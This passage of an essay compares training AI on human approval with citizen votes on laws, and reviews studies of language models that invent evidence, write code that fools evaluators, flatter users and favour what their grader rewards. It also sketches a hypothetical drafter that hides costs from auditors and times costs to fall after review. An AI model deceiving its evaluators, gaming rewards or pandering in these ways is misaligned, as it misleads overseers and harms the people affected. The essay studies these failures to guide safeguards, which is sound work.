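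Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing, and it also quoted the passage selectively. The original model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, while the trained model's arguments for a false conclusion were consistent. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program from the trained model passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's full set of tests, and the original model's program passed 58 percent, but the evaluator caught the mistake only in the original model's program.

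The models had about 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024, and the evaluators worked alone for a few minutes. Stronger models and more careful evaluators could produce a different result. A later re-examination also found a more serious problem with the experiment.

### The passage that the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the original paper's code and re-ran part of its reading experiment. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. In the re-run, it learned to give the same answer letter almost every time.

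The three critics then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training instead of falling as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the original failure also depended on the older model or its instructions.

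This badly weakens the reading result as evidence about ordinary RLHF. However, the critics did not repeat the human evaluations, and they re-ran only the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task. They found milder versions of the same fault in the programming task, where the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this mattered. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

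That defence is more persuasive for citizen review than for a well-run training process. A voter who reads the campaign arguments but not the law is in much the same position as a reward model given the argument but not the passage. The repaired experiment suggests that honesty may be a drafter's easiest way to win if its judges can check arguments against the source. But voters have no source they can check to find out what a tax reform will cost in ten years.

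Later work found misleading behaviour in a model that did have the relevant facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants trained to satisfy customers immediately. They controlled whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When it didn't, one assistant falsely said or implied that the feature was present 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

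The assistant's internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims did, so it seems to have stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. By contrast, the models that Wei and colleagues trained on Old Bailey cases increasingly labelled their own false claims as accurate. A developer therefore can't rely on a drafting model to report whether its claims are true.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each misleading tactic worsened customers' purchases. Before training, unsupported claims and true statements that gave a false impression were the most harmful, with no clear difference between them. After training, the estimated harm from misleading true statements nearly doubled, making them clearly the most harmful. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, much as the ballot label for Proposition 58 described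 bilingual teaching without mentioning the repeal. All these tactics also became more common in answers to a broader set of advice questions and to political questions, but the increases were much smaller than in the shop.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case outside the laboratory was an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

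OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

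Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future updates over behavioural concerns even when users' ratings looked good.

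The trial worked much like a vote in which experts could advise but not block the result. With more users, it would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but would not have shown whether the model's advice was good. Citizens' approval of a draft policy has the same limitation, so a large majority does not justify ignoring reviewers, even if they can say only that something seems wrong.

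### What flattery does to people who like it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people preferred advice that made them behave worse towards others. The researchers first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Reddit users are not a perfect moral standard, but the models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

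In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, participants received either flattering advice about a personal conflict or advice that challenged them. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering version felt about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. The effects were larger when people only imagined a conflict. Participants rated the flattering advice as better, trusted its source more and were more inclined to use it again.

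These are stated intentions rather than observed behaviour, and newer models have replaced many of those tested. But the experiments show why asking users whether they were satisfied would miss the harm. Much of it falls on the other person in the quarrel, who has no chance to rate the answer. Children who will repay a school bond are in a similar position.

Telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce its effect. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more. A drafter seen as neutral might therefore do more damage by flattering voters than a politician would, since most voters already know politicians want to please them.

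### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues trace it to raters who favour agreement. Their theorems describe how training spreads a feature that earns higher scores, and in their account optimization amplifies the raters' bias but does not create it. They propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it already was.

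That remedy would achieve little if most of the sycophancy were already present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three families of open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. A model usually learns first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to favour the answers that raters prefer. The table gives sycophancy scores just before and just after this last stage.

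| Behaviour | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them in giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Even the largest rise, 7.2 points, was small compared with the level before preference training. The training examples also suggest that most of the sycophancy came from earlier training. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the stage in which the model imitates example answers. That stage also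 used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

The two views are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues expect preference training to increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others, and these changes can cancel out in an average. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the training data were, on average, more sycophantic by their measure than the rejected ones, although this bias had a small and inconsistent effect on these models.

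A high starting level also limits how far a score can rise. In the earlier example of a drafter that defers costs, training raised the share of deferring drafts from 20 to 65 percent. The same pressure would raise a starting share of 92 percent to only about 99 percent. Tülu 3's disagreements with users' opinions fell by almost half, although the increase in agreement looks modest. But a high starting level cannot explain the cases where sycophancy fell.

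Raters could also have influenced the earlier stage indirectly, because many of the example answers were written by other models that had gone through preference training. If that training had made them more agreeable, the new models could have learned the habit by imitation. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the companies that built the other models have not released their training recipes. They also studied only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for the much larger models that a government would probably use.

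How strongly people prefer agreement depends on whom researchers ask and what they ask about. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets of human comparisons. Raters only slightly preferred more agreeable answers, often in cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, raters chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. For such claims in Community Alignment, a dataset for which researchers recruited raters across five countries to study their values, raters chose the more agreeable answer 2 points less often.

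The datasets contain different conversations, so the raters may not account for the whole difference. Still, Chatbot Arena users judged answers to their own questions and could pick whichever they liked. Voters are in a similar position when they judge a policy that affects them. Citizens recruited to assess a draft on behalf of others might reward flattery less.

Removing human approval from the reward would not necessarily stop a model from agreeing with users too readily. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final training stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. A policy drafter built on a general-purpose model could therefore tend to agree with citizens before it received any votes. Its developers would have to measure that tendency directly, whatever reward they used.

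### Models that side with their grader

A model can learn to please people without representing what its judges want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether training also teaches a model to work out what its grader rewards and act on it. The grader was an automated process that scored answers during training. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

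Researchers trained two copies of the same model version on thousands of invented documents each. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cared mainly about its developers' wishes would break the promise more often when it believed the leaders wanted the task finished.

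The late version did the opposite, breaking the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also increasingly chose what the grader preferred over what users or OpenAI's leaders preferred. When the documents gave users and leaders conflicting preferences, training changed the models' choices much less.

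Højmark and colleagues ran most of their tests on coding, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The o3 versions were unfinished models, but gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released, also shifted towards the grader, by an average of 33 percentage points. The o3 result is evidence that training can move a model towards pursuing approval even when nobody intends it to, so it bears on which of the three drafters described earlier would result from training.

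The 9 percent figure is partly encouraging. If citizens reliably rejected dishonest drafts, a drafter that pursued approval would have a reason to be honest. But it would have no such reason where it expected nobody to look, such as in the detailed regulations that follow a vote. Years of honest ballot summaries would then be weak evidence of how it would write those regulations.

### Flattery, deception and the pursuit of approval

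A drafter can flatter citizens' beliefs by proposing what they already think will work. Suppose a town believes longer prison sentences will reduce burglary, but the drafter has good evidence that street lighting would do more. If it proposes longer sentences anyway, it is pandering, much as GPT-4o did when it endorsed a user's bad idea. The draft may describe the sentences accurately, so a fact-checker might find no errors. Developers could test for pandering by giving the drafter the same evidence with different opinion polls and checking whether its recommendation changes.

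Such a test must distinguish beliefs from values. If polls show that residents prefer a quiet town to a richer one, the drafter should change its proposal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, because a model should respect a genuine preference but correct a false claim.

A drafter that misleads its reviewers can win approval for a policy they would reject if they understood it. The closest parallels in language models are the tangled programs described by Wen and colleagues and the selective sales pitches described by Liang and colleagues. In a draft law, a drafter might similarly make a promise about this year's tax rate without mentioning the total repayment. Someone needs information that the draft leaves out to catch this, so a poll of satisfied voters would not reveal it.

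A drafter that aims for approval may flatter, mislead or tell the truth, depending on what it expects to work. It might publish a careful budget for a measure auditors will examine and hide the costs of one they will skip. To detect this, observers would need to change what the drafter believes about its reviewers and see whether its drafts change, as Højmark and colleagues did. Comparing audited drafts with unaudited ones would also help, but only if the drafter could not tell in advance which ones the auditors would choose.

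Removing one of these behaviours may leave the others in place. Penalizing false statements would not stop a drafter from pandering. Training it to contradict popular beliefs could even encourage it to invent evidence for its unpopular proposals. If it pursues approval as a goal, it may use each new safeguard to learn what its reviewers check.

### Raters and voters

Rating a model's answer and voting on a law are both judgments of a text, but the conditions are quite different.

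| | Training on human feedback | Citizen review |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Hired raters, users, or a reward model that predicts them | Everyone who votes |
| How often | Thousands to millions of times | Usually a few times a year |
| What they can check | Sometimes the answer itself, by running a program or reading a source | The text, but rarely its effects |
| Public criticism | Little or none at the moment of rating | Opponents, journalists and sometimes courts |
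| Who bears the cost of a mistake | Users and the people their actions affect, but seldom hired raters | Voters, and people who were outvoted or could not vote |

A drafter trained on simulated citizens would learn under much the same conditions as in RLHF, with a model predicting approval and nobody arguing back. The experiments on language models are therefore a better guide to what a drafter would learn than to whether its drafts would pass. Developers could make training more like real politics by adding simulated opponents, but these would have to find the same faults that real opponents would.

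In a real vote, citizens' main advantage over raters is that they can hear from critics. None of Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard anyone argue that the model was wrong. A public campaign can offset the effect of ballot wording, as it seems to have done for California's Proposition 23. But opponents can publicise only the problems they notice, and the Swiss opponents missed the biggest one.

Voters have a larger stake in the result than hired raters do, but less reason to check carefully. In the reading experiment, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so careful checking could double their pay. A voter may lose thousands of francs if a bad law passes, but her vote will almost never decide the result. The money she can expect to save by reading the law may therefore not be worth an evening of her time.

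Large numbers of voters help only when their mistakes differ, and even then a majority vote can turn a moderate increase in how often individuals are fooled into a near-certain mistake. Suppose that 101 people independently judge the same wrong answer, and each is as likely to accept it as people were in the first reading setup. A majority would accept the answer about 3 percent of the time at the pre-training rate of 41.0 percent, and more than 99 percent of the time at the post-training rate of 65.1 percent. The actual change would be less extreme, because nearly everyone accepts some wrong answers and hardly anyone accepts others.

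The comparison with sycophancy is weakest where citizens want different things. A chatbot can tell a landlord that rents are too low and his tenant that they are too high, because neither sees the other's conversation. But the same rent law applies to both of them, and whichever side loses has a reason to expose its faults. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GPT‑4o. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

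A drafter could try to please both sides with vague wording, or flatter the majority and ignore everyone else. Flattering a majority may be worse than flattering one user, because the law also binds the people who voted against it, and a tenant can't opt out of a rent law the way she can stop using a chatbot she dislikes.

The drafter could also explain the law to each citizen in a private conversation, but this would restore the conditions that favour sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The landlord and the tenant could then both believe that the same law favoured them. A public record of these explanations would let opponents and journalists compare them, though citizens would have to consent to sharing their conversations or have their names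 removed.

Mistakes are also much harder to undo in law than in a chatbot. OpenAI needed no vote to restore the old version of GPT-4o, and did so within about five days of starting to release the new one. The Swiss tax reform stayed in force even after a court found that voters had been misinformed.

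## Judging after the consequences are known

Misleading framing, deferred costs and obscure provisions can all win votes because citizens judge a policy before they have experienced its effects. An obvious remedy is to ask them to judge it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS*, using the kind of shopping assistant they later studied in *Machine Bullshit*.

### Rating advice after the outcome

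The quality of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. A customer who rates a shopping assistant on the spot has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the assistant influences that guess. It can earn a high rating by finding her a good television or by making her expect too much of a bad one. If she rates the assistant after the television arrives, exaggeration no longer helps. Unlike a penalty for dishonest persuasion, this approach doesn't need an auditor to spot the dishonesty.

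Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. After the customer chose, a second model generated the consequences, and the customer saw them before giving a rating. The simulator can work without access to the conversation, so the assistant cannot improve the simulated outcome by being persuasive. They argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

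In the main experiment, each simulated customer wanted a feature, such as 8K resolution, and chose one of three products or none. Only the assistant could see the full specifications. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

An assistant based on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. At least 71 percent of its customers must therefore have bought something that lacked the feature they wanted, and they would have done better on average by leaving the shop. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18.

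The researchers then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase had the required feature, and buyers could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
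| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If people had voted right after the conversation, an assistant that helped them and one that harmed them would have nearly tied. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies, but the gap in true utility between the two assistants is large.

Participants who bought nothing did not learn any more about the products, so someone whom an assistant had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. Citizens who reject a useful levee are in the same position. Hindsight therefore corrects mistaken approvals much better than mistaken rejections.

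Training on hindsight also did little to stop the model from adapting its answers to users' preferences. On a standard test of this sycophancy, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.667 after training with hindsight and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings. Training a model not to lie about televisions may therefore not teach it to contradict popular beliefs when it drafts policy.

### How much of the outcome reviewers must see

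Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees enough of the outcome will choose almost as well as one who sees all of it. Let D be the true difference in total value between two outcomes, and let N be how many periods ahead the rater can see. The probability that she prefers the first outcome lies between σ(β(D − ε)) and σ(β(D + ε)), where

ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better outcome. The discount factor γ is below 1, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest values possible in one period. As N grows, ε shrinks towards zero.

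The theorem assumes that no single period can be arbitrarily good or bad, that later periods count for less, and that the rater's mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference grows. It also assumes that what she sees is accurate, and it deals only with consequences she has not seen yet.

Public policy can require a very long wait. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 86 percent of the largest possible difference between two policies is still to come after five years, 55 percent after 20 years, and 23 percent after 50 years. Many policies show their main effects much sooner, but a vote on Poway's loan ten years after the district borrowed the money would have come before the first repayment.

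### Letting a model judge long-term interests

A developer who cannot wait for outcomes could instead tell a model to consider people's long-term interests. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tried this with four models and 100 invented American voters. As a "delegate", the model predicted how each voter would vote on a proposal. As a "trustee", it estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes or a no. In one version, it scored each option from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods and added up the scores:

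U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. When α is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

On five issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation, trustees that gave more weight to the future usually moved closer to the experts' views. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent among delegates to nearly 100 percent among trustees. The smallest model, GPT-4o mini, was an exception. It agreed with experts slightly less overall, and its answers changed depending on how the question was worded.

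On issues where experts disagree, the trustees also moved towards the models' own opinions. Before introducing any voters, Fulay and colleagues asked each model for its own view. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own view 57 percent of the time as a delegate and 72 percent as a trustee. For GPT-4o, agreement rose from 63 to 83 percent. Across the models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

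Most of the change came from voters who the models had predicted would disagree with them. On contested issues, votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the model's view 19 percent of the time under delegates and 62 percent under trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent. Poorer voters' votes also changed more than richer voters' did.

The improvement and the bias may both come from the models' own opinions. On all five consensus issues, every model already agreed with the experts, so a trustee that voted for its own opinion would also have looked better informed. Issues on which a model's first opinion was wrong would be a better test. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the trustees served their interests or whether real people would want such a representative.

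In the shopping experiment, the customer had said what she wanted, and the simulator showed only whether she got it. A trustee model predicts a voter's future and also judges how good that future would be for her. If it votes yes when she would have voted no, its vote may reflect information she lacks or just a different opinion. A drafter trained to satisfy such trustees would be optimizing for the model's judgment of public benefit. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustee models could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide them.

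### Stockholm's trial before the vote

Citizens can still judge a policy themselves if they try it before voting on it, as the players in the Democratic AI game did. Stockholm did this in 2006 with a charge for driving into or out of the inner city. The trial began in January, officials measured its effects on traffic, the environment and the regional economy, and the charge ended before a referendum in September.

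During Stockholm's trial of a congestion charge, traffic across the zone's boundary fell by about 22 percent, and 53 percent of voters then chose to bring the charge back. A vote before the trial would probably have failed. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that support among people with an opinion was 34 percent in 2005, 53 percent during the trial and 68 percent by 2011. Trials can therefore win support for good policies that voters would otherwise reject, as long as somebody is willing to impose the trial. In Stockholm, the small Green party had demanded the trial in return for supporting the national government.

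Eliasson finds that only a small part of the shift came from people seeing the benefits and changing their minds. Beliefs about whether the charge reduced congestion changed little, and by 2011 they had fallen back to roughly their 2004 level. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect. Drivers' reports also implied that car trips had dropped by only 5 to 10 percent, when private trips had fallen by about 30 percent.

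Eliasson suggests that people came to see the charge as an environmental measure instead of a tax. They may also have grown used to it, or found that the problems they had feared never appeared. The share of positive press articles also rose, from 3 to 42 percent. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support declined slightly after later changes to the systems in Stockholm and Gothenburg.

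This makes approval in hindsight a weaker measure of results. The traffic data show that the charge worked, but the rise in approval is poor evidence of that, because people might also have come to approve of a charge that achieved much less. A drafter could exploit this by getting a mediocre policy into force and waiting for people to accept it.

### Expiry dates and second votes

A government could apply the same idea more widely by making laws expire unless citizens renew them after a published evaluation. If the Swiss tax reform had been set to expire five years after the 2008 vote, citizens would have voted again in 2013, knowing that companies had registered hundreds of billions of francs for tax-free repayment. Companies would also have known from the start that the rule might end, which would have weakened the court's reason for protecting their plans. But some might have hurried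 to pay out their premiums before the deadline, making the early losses larger.

An expiry date would have helped much less in Poway, because voters could have refused further borrowing but the district would still have owed investors $981 million. For commitments like this, a second vote has to come after the terms are known but before anyone signs the contract. The Poway board, for example, could have put the 2011 repayment schedule to voters.

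A drafter that knows the date of the second vote can also time a policy's costs to fall after it. Suppose it can save a town $2 million a year by neglecting bridges, which will then need $40 million of repairs in the eighth year. If the law expires after five years, voters will see $10 million of savings and bridges that still look sound. Moving the vote to the tenth year would expose this plan, but the drafter could look for another whose costs begin in the eleventh. Choosing the date at random would make the timing harder, but would not help with costs that fall after every possible date.

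Good policies can fail the second vote for the same reason. For example, voters who paid for a levee will have seen no benefit from it if no flood comes before that vote.

Even when results arrive in time, they can be hard to interpret. Suppose a town has 100 road accidents in a typical year and a new speed limit prevents 10 of them. If accidents happen independently, the town still has more than a one-in-five chance of recording more accidents in the year after the change than in the year before. Comparing many towns, some with the limit and some without, would be much more reliable. But the evaluators need to plan the comparison before the policy starts, and someone other than the drafter should choose what they measure.

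The renewal vote also changes which side benefits from confusion. Swiss voters who don't understand a proposal tend to vote to keep the existing law. By the renewal vote, the drafter's policy is the existing law, so voters who still don't understand it may vote to keep it.

Second votes are therefore most useful against misleading framing, because people can compare what was promised with what happened, although the policy's supporters can still frame the results. They also help against obscure provisions when someone records the effects, as the Swiss tax authorities did. They do not help against costs that arrive after the second vote, and may encourage a drafter to defer costs further.

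### Citizen panels and independent costings

Some costs will not be known in time for a second vote, so citizens also need better information before the first one. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review brings together 20 to 24 randomly chosen voters for four or five days to study a ballot measure. They question supporters, opponents and independent experts, then write a page of findings and arguments for the official voters' pamphlet.

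*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 such panels in five states, with 10,872 voters. About 60 percent of voters who had seen a panel's statement correctly answered a typical factual question about the measure, compared with 44 percent of those who had not. Elsewhere in the paper, the gain is about 10 points. Sixty percent of voters who read the statement alongside the official guide answered correctly, compared with 49 percent of those who read only the guide.

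Democrats and Republicans learned about equally from the statements. But the average effect was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small by the usual statistical standard. On three of the 69 questions with enough data, the statement seemed to make people less accurate. These three results could be due to chance, since none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

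The first Oregon panel showed both the value and the limits of the method. In 2010, it examined a measure, supported by about 70 percent of voters, to lengthen some minimum prison sentences. The panel found possible side effects that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered, and voted 21 to 3 against it. According to Gastil, reading the panel's statement doubled the number of people leaning against the measure, but it still passed. He also says the statement made voters' beliefs more accurate, but the later study of all 13 panels found no such gain for this panel.

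A panel could find an obscure provision or a late repayment before anyone votes, but it would struggle to keep up with an AI that drafted hundreds of laws a year. Money is another constraint. Oregon law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 250.149 — Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels*, requires the state's review commission to determine four months before a general election whether it has enough money to do its work.

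Independent fiscal councils are permanent bodies that check a government's budget forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) compared forecasts with results in 27 European Union countries. Having a council was associated with smaller errors in forecasts of the budget balance excluding interest payments, by about 1 percent of GDP. That difference is roughly two thirds of the average error, but the estimate is imprecise and only weakly significant. Evidence that councils made forecasts less optimistic was weaker still.

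Beetsma and colleagues also found that countries with stricter fiscal rules produced more optimistic budget forecasts. They suggest that governments used them to appear to comply, which would be another example of Goodhart's law. Disclosure rules such as California's could fail in the same way if the drafter produced the required estimates.

Relatively few councils estimate the cost of individual measures, partly because the work takes many staff. In the Netherlands, CPB, the government's economic forecaster, has long done so for whole election programmes. *Evaluating election platforms* (Bos and Teulings, 2011) examines the practice after 25 years. Parties can refuse, and CPB's *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023) covers only eight of them, not including the far-right PVV, which went on to win the most seats. DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023)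 reports that a growing number of parties stay out, arguing that CPB's models are "neo liberal" and consider only money.

Costing would therefore have to be compulsory for an AI drafter, and the agency would need its own data. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes a similar separation for AI agents, with an evaluator that checks information from outside systems instead of relying on text that the agent wrote. An agency that only checked the arithmetic in a drafter's report could miss a cost that the report left out. The parties' complaint about CPB is partly justified, since any costing model leaves out some effects, and a drafter that had to score well on the model would learn to favour policies whose harms the model omits.

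### Simulated consequences

Only simulated hindsight could show voters a repayment due in 2051 before they approve the loan. It would also suit training, because real votes are too rare to train on.

The Stockholm charge shows that a simulation can be better than people's own impressions. A standard transport model predicted that traffic across the boundary would fall by 16 percent during charging hours, and the comparable measured fall was 20 percent. But transport planners had long experience of how drivers respond to costs and travel times, and nobody has comparable evidence on how a new pension system will work in 40 years.

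In the shopping experiment, the assistant's own underlying model could serve as the simulator. True utility was then 0.12, compared with 0.18 when a much larger model was the simulator. This is encouraging, but the simulator had an easy task because whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple yes-or-no fact. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect would require more elaborate simulations.

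Their argument about inaccurate simulators is also not enough for policy drafting. Hiding the conversation from the simulator stops the assistant from gaining by exaggeration, but a drafter can still gain by choosing policies that the simulator overrates. If a simulator underestimates maintenance costs, a drafter trained on its ratings will favour buildings that are expensive to maintain, even if it describes them honestly.

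The simulated verdict is then a new proxy, and the A = B + E model applies again, with E as the simulator's error. Suppose these errors are normally distributed, independent of the benefits and half as widely spread as them. The best-scoring of 1,000 drafts will look 3.6 units better than average and actually be 2.9 units better, compared with 2.3 units if voters choose and their errors are as widely spread as the benefits. But if the simulation stops after 20 years, its errors will be largest for the policies that defer the most costs past that point, and the advantage could disappear.

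Correcting the simulator whenever someone finds a fault would help, but the drafter would adapt to the corrected version. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this cycle in AI training and notes that it is especially visible when the evaluator is weaker than the model it judges. A public agency with an older model and a small staff could easily be the weaker evaluator.

The risk is greater if the drafter runs the simulation itself. The drafter could assume high growth, end the forecast just before a large payment, or rerun the model until the policy looked good, and voters would see only the favourable result. An independent agency could fix the assumptions and time horizon before the drafter submits anything, and publish its forecasts so that others could compare them with what happened. Five years of accurate traffic forecasts would be a good reason to trust the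 agency's next traffic forecast, but little reason to trust its pension forecasts for 2066.
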